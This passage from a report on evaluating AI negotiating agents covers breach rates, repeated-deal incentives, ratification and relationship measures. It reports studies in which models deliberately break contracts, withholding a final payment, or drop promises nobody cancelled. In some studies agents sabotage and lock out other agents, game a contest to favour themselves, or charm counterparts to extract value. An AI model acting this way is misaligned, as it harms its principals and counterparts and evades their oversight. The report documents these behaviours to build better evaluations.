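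The six environments combine three levels of uncertainty with two levels of wealth (how much the customer values the food and how much cash the caterer starts with). At the highest level of uncertainty, mozzarella costs either $1 or $3, half to all of an order arrives, and up to two units of each ingredient spoil each time, with odds that only the caterer knows.

The researchers paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in all nine combinations of customer and caterer, three times in each environment. Of the 162 negotiations, 159 ended in a contract. For each contract, the researchers calculated the probability that a well-run caterer could fulfil every term if the customer paid on time. The average was 90.0%, and 77.4% of the contracts met the researchers' standard of at least 95%.

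They also calculated what each side could expect to gain if both tried to comply. By this measure, 84.9% of the contracts benefited both sides. In the other 24, at least one side's expected result was worse than no deal. Uncertainty was the main cause. In the four environments with little or no uncertainty, all nine pairings benefited both sides on average. With high uncertainty, seven pairings did when the food was worth more and the caterer had more cash, but only three did when the food was worth less and the caterer had less cash.

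Good contracts were possible despite high uncertainty. Even in the hardest environment, a simple program that opened with a high demand and gradually conceded could reach mutually beneficial contracts without knowing the other side's private information. The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the researchers ran it with many different outside options and plotted only its best contracts. But the models did overlook an obvious tool, since none of their contracts included a clause for substituting dishes, making up a shortfall later or deducting it from a payment. When told to consider such clauses, the models added more of them, but this did little to raise the probability of fulfilling the contract.

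Sajja and colleagues tell us less about ambiguity because their prompts required agents to state every price, quantity and payment. A model translated all 159 contracts into formal terms, and a manual check found no mistakes. Contracts between real firms would probably be harder to translate.

*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that an agent could never have kept because of how it was deployed. For example, S's agent might promise to send B a progress report next Tuesday, when it will no longer be running. An evaluator can check for such promises by listing everything the agent has promised to do itself and confirming that it has the tools, memory and permissions to do it.

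Agents can also forget promises they could have kept. In 64% of runs in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a Llama model with no policy to follow dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. The rate was 36% for GPT-6 Luna and 8% for a Gemma model. A simulation that goes straight from signing to delivery would miss this, so the evaluator should give the agents other work in between.

### A reason to cheat

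Sajja and colleagues also tested whether models keep contracts when they could gain by breaking them. They used 180 ready-made contracts, so that a model's poor negotiating couldn't affect the results. Each model dealt with a program that kept its own side of the contract until the model broke the contract, and then stopped keeping its own side too. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract. The last row shows the result when the same program took the model's place.

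| | As customer | As caterer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Program that tries to comply | 0% | 2.8% |

The program's 2.8% breach rate is a baseline for breaches caused by bad luck, because the program broke contracts only when it ran short of ingredients or cash. The models had far higher rates and kept breaking contracts that a careful caterer would have had a 95% chance of fulfilling.

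GPT-5.6 Sol typically paid on time until all the food had arrived, then withheld the last payment, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. Evaluators should therefore look especially closely at the last thing each side has to do. An agent can protect its principal by keeping the final payment small or by having a third party hold the money.

Another model read the agents' reasoning and judged why they had broken the contracts. It classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 55.6% of the caterers'. Among the caterers, 89.3% of Claude's breaches were deliberate, while 65.5% of Gemini's were planning failures, such as not having enough ingredients. A penalty might change Claude's behaviour, but Gemini would need to plan better. These figures are preliminary because the judge made only one pass and the researchers left out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches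 as a customer, for which they had no usable reasoning.

The prompts told the models to maximise their own utility, so an agent that kept the last payment was arguably following its instructions. When the researchers told agents not to break a contract first, or told them they would deal with the same party again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Following these instructions cost the agents money. With both instructions, caterers earned much less than the compliant program.

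The researchers also presented the hardest environment as AI hosting instead of catering, with every sum of money multiplied by 1,000 and the rest of the problem unchanged. Claude's rate of breaking contracts first, averaged over both roles and several kinds of counterpart, rose from 32.0% to 56.7%. Evaluators should therefore test an agent with the prompt and the kind of contract it will have in actual use.

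*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises in six simple games with three to five players. Each of nine models was told what it had publicly announced it would do, then chose in private. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, though some of these breaches hurt nobody, as when an agent had volunteered for a job that another agent was also going to do. When an agent could gain at the group's expense by breaking its promise, it did so 38.4% of the time, and this rate is a better guide to how it might treat a counterpart.

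Shi and colleagues assigned these promises, so the models weren't breaking commitments they had negotiated themselves. The researchers think models would probably break their own promises too, but they didn't test this. They also found that the models' reasoning mostly didn't acknowledge breaking a promise. An evaluator who searched the reasoning for an intention to cheat would miss many cases, so it is safer to compare what agents did with what they had promised.

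### When the next deal is worth more than cheating

A party that could gain by cheating today may still keep its word if it expects to deal with the other party again. Suppose B and S expect to make the same deal every month, and each will stop dealing for good if the other cheats. Let R be one side's gain in a month when it keeps the deal, and T its gain in a month when it cheats. Once they stop dealing, both sides return to their outside options and gain nothing.

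Let δ be the weight that a side puts on the next round, between 0 and 1. It combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much the side values later gains compared with gains today. If both sides keep the deal every month, each side's total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Cheating gives it T once and nothing afterwards. Keeping the deal is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T, which rearranges to

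δ ≥ 1 − R/T

With fast delivery and a long contract, S gains R = 30 + p by keeping the deal. Delivering late saves it 10 points, so T = 40 + p. At a price of 12.5, S needs a weight of at least 1 − 42.5/52.5 = 0.19 to keep the deal. If S values next month's gains as much as this month's, a one-in-five chance of another order is enough to make it deliver on time.

B can cheat too, by refusing to pay once the goods have arrived. This saves it p points, so with the same delivery and contract its R is 55 − p and its T is 55. The deal holds only if the weight on the next round is high enough for both sides.

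| Deal | S's gain | Weight S needs | B's gain | Weight B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast, long, 0 | 30 | 0.25 | 55 | 0 |
| fast, long, 12.5 | 42.5 | 0.19 | 42.5 | 0.23 |
| fast, long, 40 | 70 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.73 |
| fast, short, 20 | 0 | 1 | 45 | 0.31 |

A side that gains little from a deal has little to lose when the relationship ends. In the last row, S gains nothing by keeping the deal, so it will deliver late unless it values the next round as much as this one. At a price of 40 with a long contract, S has good reason to keep the deal, but B can save 40 points by not paying and would lose a relationship worth only 15 points a month. If both sides put a weight of 0.5 on the next round, a deal at 12.5 will last but one at 40 won't. An agent that bargains for every last point can therefore cause its own principal to lose the whole relationship.

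A lopsided deal can still last, because durability also depends on how much each party could gain by cheating. At a price of 0, S gains much less than B but needs a weight of only 0.25, since cheating would save it just 10 points.

Sajja and colleagues prove a more general version of the condition, in which the weight must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where P is a side's gain in each round after the relationship breaks down. When P is zero, the formula reduces to 1 − R/T. A party that can easily find another trading partner has less reason to keep its word, so the weight it needs is higher. For example, if S could immediately find another buyer worth half as much to it as B, P would be 21.25 and the weight S needs at a price of 12.5 would rise from 0.19 to 0.32.

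The condition makes other assumptions that may not hold:

- Each side always finds out when the other has cheated. If B noticed only half of S's late deliveries, S would again need a weight of 0.32 instead of 0.19.
- Each side really will stop dealing with a cheat. In ContractSim, the models did this in at least 89.5% of the games in which the other side broke the contract first. But Claude Opus 5, as a caterer, lost almost $20 on average to a customer that never paid before it stopped buying ingredients.
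- Neither side knows which round will be the last. If they both know, each has a reason to cheat in that round. This removes the reason to behave well in the round before, and the same argument works back to the first round.
- A cheat can't come back under another name. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a stable reputation to protect. Any penalty should therefore fall on the principal.

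The condition also leaves out goodwill, which can keep a party to a deal that it could profitably break.

The evaluator still has to test whether agents respond to the condition, which only identifies when keeping a deal is profitable. She can tell S's agent the chance of another order and vary that chance. At a price of 12.5, an agent that followed the condition would deliver late when the chance was 10% and on time when it was 30%. If S's agent still delivered late at 90%, the prospect of future business would not protect the deal.

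*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting language models to cooperate. One of its games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. By the general formula, cooperation can last when the weight on the next round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

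All the models defected when they played only once. The researchers then tried repeating the game with the same partner, showing players each other's past behaviour, and letting them delegate the choice to a mediator or sign contracts with payments that depended on what each player did. Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation from repeated play deteriorated drastically when the other players varied.

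This is a good reason to put incentives into the contract when possible, instead of relying on future business. Any charge of more than 10 points for late delivery would remove S's reason to be late in normal times, even if S never expected to deal with B again. The 40-point charge in the port strike example would do this and still let S deliver late when being on time was too expensive. But someone has to be able to enforce the charge, and ambiguous terms would make that harder.

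### When agents all act alike

Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic sees this as part of a wider pattern in which agents built on the same model make the same choice in the same situation. It links the price-floor collusion to the same pattern, so similarity between agents may also help harmful agreements form.

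An average breach rate would hide the risk that many suppliers using the same agent break their contracts at once. Suppose 1,000 suppliers each have a 5% chance of breaking a contract in a given month. If they decide independently, B's industry can expect about 50 broken contracts a month and can probably find replacements. If they all use the same agent and face the same temptation, there may be no broken contracts for many months and then 1,000 in a single month. The average is the same in both cases, so the evaluator should also report how often failures happen together. As with bargaining, she should test different models together as well as copies of one model.

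Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents can reach an agreement after a conflict has started. Three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite one shared program, but in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in the way, and they began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model, lasting up to four hours, and recorded how they ended:

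- By force, if one agent locked the others out.
- By passivity, if all but one gave up.
- By truce, if all of them agreed to a resolution.
- Unsettled, if the conflict was still going on at the end.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful cases, the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, undid the damage and asked a human to step in. That was sensible, since none of them had the authority to choose the language.

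The 98% figure for Mythos 5 includes some episodes in which one agent first won by force and then reversed what it had done, so a record of the final outcome alone would miss the earlier harm. Agents that reach a truce also may not keep it. To test whether a truce lasts, an evaluator could let the agents keep working afterward and give one of them an opportunity to finish its original task at the others' expense.

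### Asking the principals

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest to find which programming language ran best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losing agents gracefully gave up what their users had asked for. Those users had not agreed to the contest and might well reject the result, even though from the agents' side this looks like a peaceful agreement that everyone kept.

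A ratification test can find such cases. After the agents sign, but before anyone pays or delivers, the evaluator shows each principal the terms in plain language. The principal can accept them or take its outside option. B should reject a deal with slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20, because its outside option is worth 5 points more. When a principal rejects a deal, the evaluator should ask whether the terms were worse than its outside option, the agent exceeded its instructions, or the principal changed its mind. Only the first two are clearly the agent's fault.

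Principals can also accept poor deals. The people in Project Deal who got worse prices but thought their deals just as fair would presumably have ratified them. A high ratification rate therefore shows that principals are willing to go ahead, which helps in judging durability, but it isn't evidence that their agents bargained well.

The right to reject a deal can also become a bargaining tactic. If B can turn down a price of 12.5 and send its agent back to ask for 5, S's agent will learn to start higher or hold back concessions. To avoid this, the evaluator should make rejection final, so that B receives its outside option of 25 points and cannot negotiate again. In a real market, the parties could agree in advance on how long each principal has to decide.

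Even after both principals have ratified a deal, their agents must be able to identify who can cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* tested this in group chats in which different people and bots told an agent to drop something it had promised to do. With no policy to follow, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a peer cancelled it directly, mostly without checking with anyone. Qwen3.8-27B also dropped 31% of promises that nobody had cancelled, so the peer's message doesn't explain all of its dropped promises. Two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, had the opposite problem and still carried out the promise in 67% and 53% of runs after someone entitled to cancel it had done so.

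An evaluator can run the same check on S's agent between signing and delivery. In some runs, a colleague with no authority over the contract tells the agent that B no longer needs the goods. In others, the message comes from B. The agent should deliver, or at least ask B, in the first case and stop in the second.

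## Measuring the relationship the negotiation leaves

Even if the supplier delivers on time and the buyer pays in full, the buyer may decide never to deal with the supplier again. An evaluator who checks only whether the contract was fulfilled will miss the loss of every later deal between them.

When agents negotiate, one conversation can affect several relationships:

- **Between the two principals.** In Project Deal they were coworkers, who met in person to hand over whatever their agents had sold.
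- **Between a principal and its own agent.** B may think well of S and still lose confidence in an agent that paid too much.
- **Between the two agents.** An agent with no memory of earlier negotiations can't hold a grudge, however rude the other agent was. History matters only if someone stores it and gives it to the next agent.

The principals' relationship usually matters most, because they bear the gains and losses, but they may never see the conversation. If S's agent bullies B's agent into a price of 35 and B reads only the contract, B may blame S, its own agent or the market. If B reads the transcript, it will probably blame S. The evaluator should therefore decide beforehand whether the principals see the terms, a summary or everything. She could also randomize what each principal sees, to measure how much an agent's conduct affects the relationship separately from the terms.

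### The Subjective Value Inventory

In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) developed a questionnaire to measure subjective value. They first asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators to list everything that had mattered to them in two recent negotiations, one personal and one for business. Half the participants listed nothing about the terms of the agreement. Those who listed both terms and other concerns rated them about equally important (5.38 and 5.31 out of 7, respectively, for business negotiations).

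The answers fell into 20 categories, such as trust, saving face and being listened to. Fifteen negotiation experts then sorted examples from these categories into piles, and four groups emerged. The researchers drafted a large pool of questions and kept the best four for each group, 16 in total. The examples below are paraphrased.

| Part | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | whether the terms seem good | How satisfied are you with your own outcome? |
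| Self | pride, competence and acting on one's principles | Did you lose face? |
| Process | whether the talks were fair and the other side listened | Did the other side consider your needs? |
| Relationship | trust, liking and the basis for future dealings | Did the negotiation make you trust the other side? |

*Subjective Value Inventory* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2005) asks people to answer as many questions as they can even if they did not reach agreement. This is useful because every failed negotiation produces zero gain, but some end with both sides willing to try again and others end in anger.

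Feelings about the process and the relationship tended to go together, and the researchers call the combination rapport. When 104 business students negotiated a sale of recycling equipment, the points they earned correlated with how they felt about the outcome, but not with how they felt about themselves, the process or the relationship. An evaluator should report rapport separately from feelings about the outcome, because an average over all 16 questions would hide that difference.

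The questionnaire also needs some adjustment when an agent negotiates. B's purchasing manager wasn't in the conversation, so she can't say whether S's side listened unless she reads the transcript. Her answers about herself may describe how she feels about delegating the job. A language model will answer all 16 questions, but its answers rate the conversation and can't show how its principal feels.

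### What good feelings predict

The same business students later rated their former counterparts as possible teammates for an exercise that counted toward their grade. Curhan and colleagues found that students who had reported higher subjective value gave their counterparts higher ratings, while the points the students had earned made no detectable difference. Students who had earned more points were, if anything, slightly less interested in staying in touch with their counterparts professionally.

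In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) measured the results of a second negotiation. People with higher subjective value after the first round did better in the second, both individually and as a pair, even after the researchers accounted for the first round's economic results. Higher subjective value also predicted that people would be keener to negotiate with the same person again, but the economic results did not.

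The effect may last much longer than one more round. Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, followed MBA students who had negotiated real job offers. Those who reported higher subjective value at the time were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic value of their deals had no apparent effect on any of these.

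Two negotiators can also get the same terms and leave different impressions. *People prefer negotiating with women over men, study suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which women and men achieved the same financial outcomes, but people who had negotiated with a woman were more satisfied and more eager to deal with her again. A score based only on the terms would have rated the women and men equally.

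*The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences* concludes from evidence of this kind that negotiators should care how their counterparts feel, because those feelings have objective consequences. That seems right as practical advice, but most of this evidence doesn't show that the feelings cause the later results. Some pairs may be well matched, which would explain both why they enjoy the first negotiation and why they do well in the second. Controlling for the first round's terms doesn't rule this out.

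An evaluator can run the missing experiment fairly easily with AI agents. She fixes the offers that S's agent will make, has a model phrase them warmly in half the negotiations and curtly in the rest, and compares what B does in the next negotiation. Because the offers are identical, any difference must come from the tone.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Vaccaro and colleagues used the inventory to score AI agents in the MIT negotiation competition, held in February 2025. Entrants wrote prompts that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed by design only in their prompts. In the final round, 197 agents each negotiated against every other agent, in both roles, over a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. This produced 38,612 negotiations per scenario, and 180,098 in total including a preliminary round about a used table.

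The organisers measured four things:

- **Value claimed.** For the chair, this was how far the price improved on the agent's outside option. For the contracts, it was the agent's points.
- **Value created.** This was the sum of both sides' points, and applied only to the contracts.
- **Counterpart's subjective value.** The agent on the other side filled in the inventory.
- **Speed.** This was the number of messages the agents took to agree.

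If contract talks failed, each side got 500 points out of a possible 3,500. The competition counted a deal worth 2,000 points to one side and 1,500 to the other as creating 3,500 points, but the joint gain was 2,500, because the two sides would have had 1,000 points between them without a deal.

The researchers then had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. A prompt could score high or low on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

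Warm agents reached more deals, and their counterparts rated them more highly. In the contract negotiations, warm agents also earned more points and created more value. But among completed contracts alone, they earned fewer points than cold agents, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, aggressive agents were also more likely to cause an impasse.

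Some invented numbers for S's agent make these results easier to reconcile. Suppose that whenever either a warm or a cold version of the agent reaches a deal, the deal includes fast delivery and a long contract.

| S's agent | Deals in ten | Price | S's gain per deal | S's gain per negotiation | Joint gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 | 12.5 | 42.5 | 38.25 | 76.5 |
| Cold | 5 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 42.5 |

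The cold agent does better in the deals it makes but worse overall. Both agents' deals create 85 points of joint gain, so the warm agent's advantage in joint gain comes entirely from reaching agreement more often. The competition's results follow the same pattern. They suggest that warmth kept counterparts negotiating, but offer little evidence that it helped agents find better trades.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled even to claim value. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and pleasing its counterparts.

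"Therapist 2.0" shows why an evaluator can't take a counterpart's good impression of an agent as evidence that the agent treated it well. An agent can be friendly because friendliness helps it take more of the gain. If S's agent charms B's agent into accepting a price of 40, B gains only 15 of the 85 points, but B's agent may still rate S's agent highly. High ratings from counterparts that gained very little deserve a closer look.

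An agent can still claim a lot of value and leave a good impression. The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations worked through its own priorities, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it made an offer. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings in the competition. Agents that manipulated their counterparts could also claim a lot of value, but at least one of them received some of the lowest ratings as a result.

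The findings on warmth have important limits. The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. GPT-4o-mini was a small model from 2024, and rudeness might affect a newer model more or less. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. An evaluator could test this by repeating the warm and curt negotiations with B's outside option at 25 and at 0.

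The competition's agents also had no shared history, so the ratings measure first impressions. Vaccaro and colleagues leave the question of whether warmth helps more when agents can remember earlier meetings to later research.

### Ratings from a model

Using a model's ratings in place of people's would save a lot of money. In another part of the competition, people negotiated with the entrants' agents and then filled in the inventory themselves. In the first version of their paper, Vaccaro and colleagues report a correlation of 0.54 between the people's ratings and the models', where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models' ratings therefore account for a little under a third of the variation in people's. This is enough to detect a broad difference between groups of agents, but a single model rating isn't reliable enough to judge whether one conversation went well.

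An earlier approach uses a model that took no part in the conversation to score the relationship. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) places language-model characters in social situations, some of which involve bargaining, and gives each a private goal. GPT-4 then reads the conversation and scores each character on seven dimensions. The relationship score runs from −5 to 5 and reflects whether the character preserved or improved its relationships, and any effect on its reputation. The researchers found that GPT-4 could reasonably stand in for human judges of the models' conversations on relationships, goals and finances, but did so less well on some other dimensions.

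Training a model on a judge's ratings can weaken the judge's agreement with human raters. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on social conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. GPT-4 then overestimated the trained model's social ability compared with human judges. A company that rewards its negotiating agent for a judge's relationship score should expect the same problem, because the agent may learn to write what the judge scores highly without improving the relationship.

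A judge that sees only the transcript also can't tell when a deal harms one of the parties. Suppose the two agents agree on slow delivery, a long contract and a price of 20, with many thanks on both sides. The conversation looks excellent, but B is 5 points worse off than with no deal and will probably be unhappy when it finds out. An evaluator should therefore test whether the judge's relationship score predicts what the parties do when they meet again, in addition to running the checks that any model judge needs.

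### Satisfied customers with worse deals

Principals can be asked directly, but Project Deal shows that their answers may reveal little about the terms. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once with the same 69 people, each with a $100 budget. In two versions, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, rather than Opus. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, with more than 500 listed items. Participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey about them before learning which was real.

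The four markets produced 782 deals, and 161 items sold in at least two of them, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. In those comparisons, the stronger model had a price advantage of about $2.50 an item, which was statistically significant for both sellers and buyers. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average and to other Opus agents for $18.63, but these averages don't adjust for differences in what was sold.

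The survey reflected little of this. Fairness ratings averaged about 4 for both models. Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with their deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their whole bundles of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 preferred their Haiku bundle.

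Those 11 people weren't necessarily mistaken. A bundle includes the goods as well as the prices, and someone could sensibly prefer a market where Haiku found a book they loved to one where Opus saved them $3. The sample is also small, and 17 out of 28 is compatible with anything from an even split to about three-quarters of people preferring Opus. The survey therefore doesn't prove that people can't tell a good agent from a bad one.

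The fairness ratings are more troubling, because the price differences were real and the participants had seen how their agents did in the other markets. But on a scale that runs from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", opposite ratings can cancel out in the average. If half the deals scored 2 and half scored 6, the average would be 4, the midpoint, although nobody thought any deal was fair. An evaluator who uses such a scale should also report the spread.

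A principal in a real market would know less than these participants did, because it would see only one result. As Curhan and colleagues point out, negotiators outside a classroom rarely learn the best deal the other side would have accepted. Suppose B gets fast delivery and a long contract at a price of 35. B gains 20 points and may be delighted, without finding out that S would have accepted a price of 0.

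Satisfaction also depends on expectations. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who aimed higher got better results but felt worse about them. Lowering B's expectations would be easier than lowering the price, so an agent rewarded for its principal's satisfaction could warn B to expect a price of 40 and then return with 30.

For these reasons, satisfaction can't replace a measure of the outcome, and the evaluator should report the two separately. Satisfaction is still a reasonable measure of the principal's relationship with its own agent. When Anthropic asked participants, 46% said they would pay for an agent like theirs. But if customers can't see that their agent gets worse prices, a company could keep their loyalty while serving them badly.

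### What the parties do when they meet again

The evaluator can test whether a relationship has any practical value by giving B and S another chance to deal and watching what they do.

She could start by measuring, in points, how willing B is to deal with S again. After the first contract, she offers B a choice between S and a new supplier with equally good terms, then improves the new supplier's terms until B switches. If B stays until the new supplier offers 6 points more, the relationship is worth about 6 points to B. If B would leave even for slightly worse terms, the relationship has a negative value. This figure is in the same units as the gains, so she can compare it with what S's agent won by pushing harder. It can also help her predict durability, since a side that values future deals has more to lose by cheating. She has to exclude the expense and inconvenience of changing suppliers,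 which could keep B with S even if B doesn't value the relationship.

B and S could also negotiate a second time, as in the two-round study by Curhan and colleagues. The evaluator should give them new point values, because otherwise they could just remember that fast delivery and a long contract worked. She should then compare them with equally practiced pairs who have never met. If B and S reach a joint gain of 70 and the strangers reach 60, the first meeting added 10 points to B and S's joint gain. She should still check each party's gain separately, because if B's agent has learned that resistance is useless, it may quickly agree to an efficient deal that gives S nearly everything.

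The amount of information the agents share is another sign of trust. B's agent takes a risk when it reveals that fast delivery is worth 40 points to B, because S's agent can use this either to propose the trade that raises the joint gain or to demand a higher price. The evaluator can count how many of its true priorities each agent reveals in the second negotiation and compare the count with that of strangers. The count alone could be misleading, because some models disclose private information to anyone. She should also check that what the agents reveal is true.

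| Measure | What it captures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Points needed to make B switch | the value of the relationship to one side | the cost of changing suppliers |
| Joint gain in the next negotiation | whether the pair now works better together | practice, or one side giving in |
| True priorities revealed | willingness to take a risk on the other side | a model that tells everyone everything |

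For agents, the best comparison is often the same model without any record of the first meeting. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) uses this method for agents working as a team. It measures trust by how much less often an agent pays to check a teammate's work, once that teammate has proved reliable, than a copy of the agent without memory does. The more capable models reduced their checking by roughly 60–85%, while the smaller ones barely changed.

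In the buyer and supplier example, B's agent could give up a point to verify S's claim that the goods have left the warehouse. If it verifies 80% of claims when it has no record of past deals and 20% when it has one, its checking has fallen by three-quarters. The evaluator could then have S make one false claim and count how many honest deliveries it takes for the checking to fall again. In the teamwork experiments, agents regained trust more slowly than they had first formed it, and several failures close together did more lasting damage than the same number spread out. A test with only one or two rounds after a failure could therefore make the damage look permanent.

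Less checking isn't always better, because S may profit from B's trust. That gives B's agent a better reason to keep checking than a teammate would have. *Trust Between AI Agents* found that agents which kept verifying everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust, but those agents were on the same side.

### Overcharging as a cost to the relationship

If the relationship has a value, an agent that demands too much may be spending it. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, sets out a theoretical model of this. A number r measures the distance between buyer and seller. It is 1 when the relationship is undamaged and rises as the relationship gets worse, up to some maximum. Below that maximum, its value in the next round is

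1 + ρ(r − 1) + γ × A × (the amount by which the offered price exceeds the buyer's cap)

The cap is the highest price the buyer's agent may accept, and an offer below it does no damage. γ is the damage that each point above the cap does. ρ is the share of earlier damage that remains, and it is less than 1 if the relationship can recover. A is 1 if the buyer can tell who made the offer and 0 if it can't.

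Both sides can try to be fair and still damage the relationship. Suppose B's agent correctly estimates that fast delivery and a long contract are worth 55 points to B before the price, after subtracting its outside option. B insists on keeping at least 40% of that value, so it will pay at most 33. S has also told its agent to leave B 40%, but S's agent thinks the package is worth 65 to B and asks for 39, which is 6 points more than B will accept.

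With invented values of 0.1 for γ and 0.8 for ρ, this offer raises r from 1 to 1.6. If S makes no more excessive offers, r falls to 1.48 and then 1.38 over the next two rounds. If S repeats the offer every round, r climbs toward 4. S's agent could prove that it had followed its fairness rule, but that wouldn't settle the disagreement about what the package is worth. Evidence for its higher estimate might settle it, if the evidence convinced B's agent to raise the cap.

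In Xie's model, an excessive offer does damage even when the buyer rejects it, because it reveals that the seller was willing to charge that much. An evaluator who looked only at the final price would miss this. The most successful seller in the 15,000-negotiation tournament, o3, typically opened at about three times its cost. If buyers remember such openings, o3 could lose some of its advantage when it negotiates with them repeatedly.

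The seller weighs what it can gain now against the chance that the buyer will accept its offers later. Xie finds that respecting the cap is worthwhile in more situations when the seller expects more future business and when its identity carries over reliably between deals. If the seller can return under another name, A is 0 and it loses nothing by overcharging. Xie treats the distance as an economic record, so the distance can affect agents with no feelings and no memory of their own, as long as someone keeps the history.

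Xie cites evidence that unfavourable prices can reduce a firm's later sales, but does not test the model on negotiating agents. In a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010), among customers who had recently paid more for an item that the firm then discounted, seeing deeper discounts reduced later orders by 14.8% over 28 months. The effect was largest among the firm's most valuable customers. Xie also cites Dubé and Misra (2023), who estimated that personalised prices would raise a firm's profit by 19% compared with the best single price and reduce customers' total gain by 23%. Scoring a seller's agent on this month's profit would count such a profit increase but miss any orders lost in later months.

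Neither experiment involved haggling, where both sides often expect a high first offer. B may think no worse of S for opening at 39 if S soon comes down to 20. The evaluator can test this by having S's agent open at either 39 or 30 and settle at 20 in both cases, then letting B switch suppliers. If B is just as likely to stay after the higher opening, then rejected offers do little damage, and the evaluator can focus on the final price.

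## Running the evaluation and reporting the scores

An evaluator who measures gains, fairness, durability and the relationship ends up with many scores for each agent, and most agents will look good on at least one. It is hard to decide fairly which score should count most after seeing the results, so she should write down the whole procedure before the first negotiation.

### Fixing the protocol

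The protocol should specify:

- the scoring rule, including each side's points and outside option, the formula for every score, and the one score that will decide the ranking
- the pairings, so that every agent represents both the buyer (B) and the supplier (S) against the same counterparts and with the same point values
- how often to repeat each pairing, because language models choose their words partly at random and can reach different deals from the same start
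- how to score a negotiation that fails, and when to rerun one
- the model versions, settings and prompts, including those of any model that acts as a judge

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, to get steadier results. Lowering it changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure and can bias the average score.

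Failed negotiations count as zero gain, but the evaluator should also record whether the agents refused a bad deal, ran out of time or wrote something the software couldn't read. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a set of 22 social games for language models, treats an unreadable reply as a move in which the model does nothing, and continues the game. If a request to a model fails for technical reasons, the whole game is replayed. The same rules would suit negotiations, since an agent is responsible for a garbled offer but not for a network failure.

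The evaluator should also store the final terms separately from the transcript. In the 15,000-negotiation tournament of *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, agents made binding offers separately from their messages, so the researchers could calculate gains without interpreting the conversation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* instead used software that searched free conversation for key phrases, and measured a success rate of 90% in 30 negotiations. When the researchers read the three failures, they found that two were real agreements, so the true rate was about 97%. In one of the two, the agents had settled on exact quantities but never wrote "ACCEPT". Software faults can also distort measures of conduct. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues attribute most leaks of private information in the six-party game to bugs.

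### How many negotiations to run

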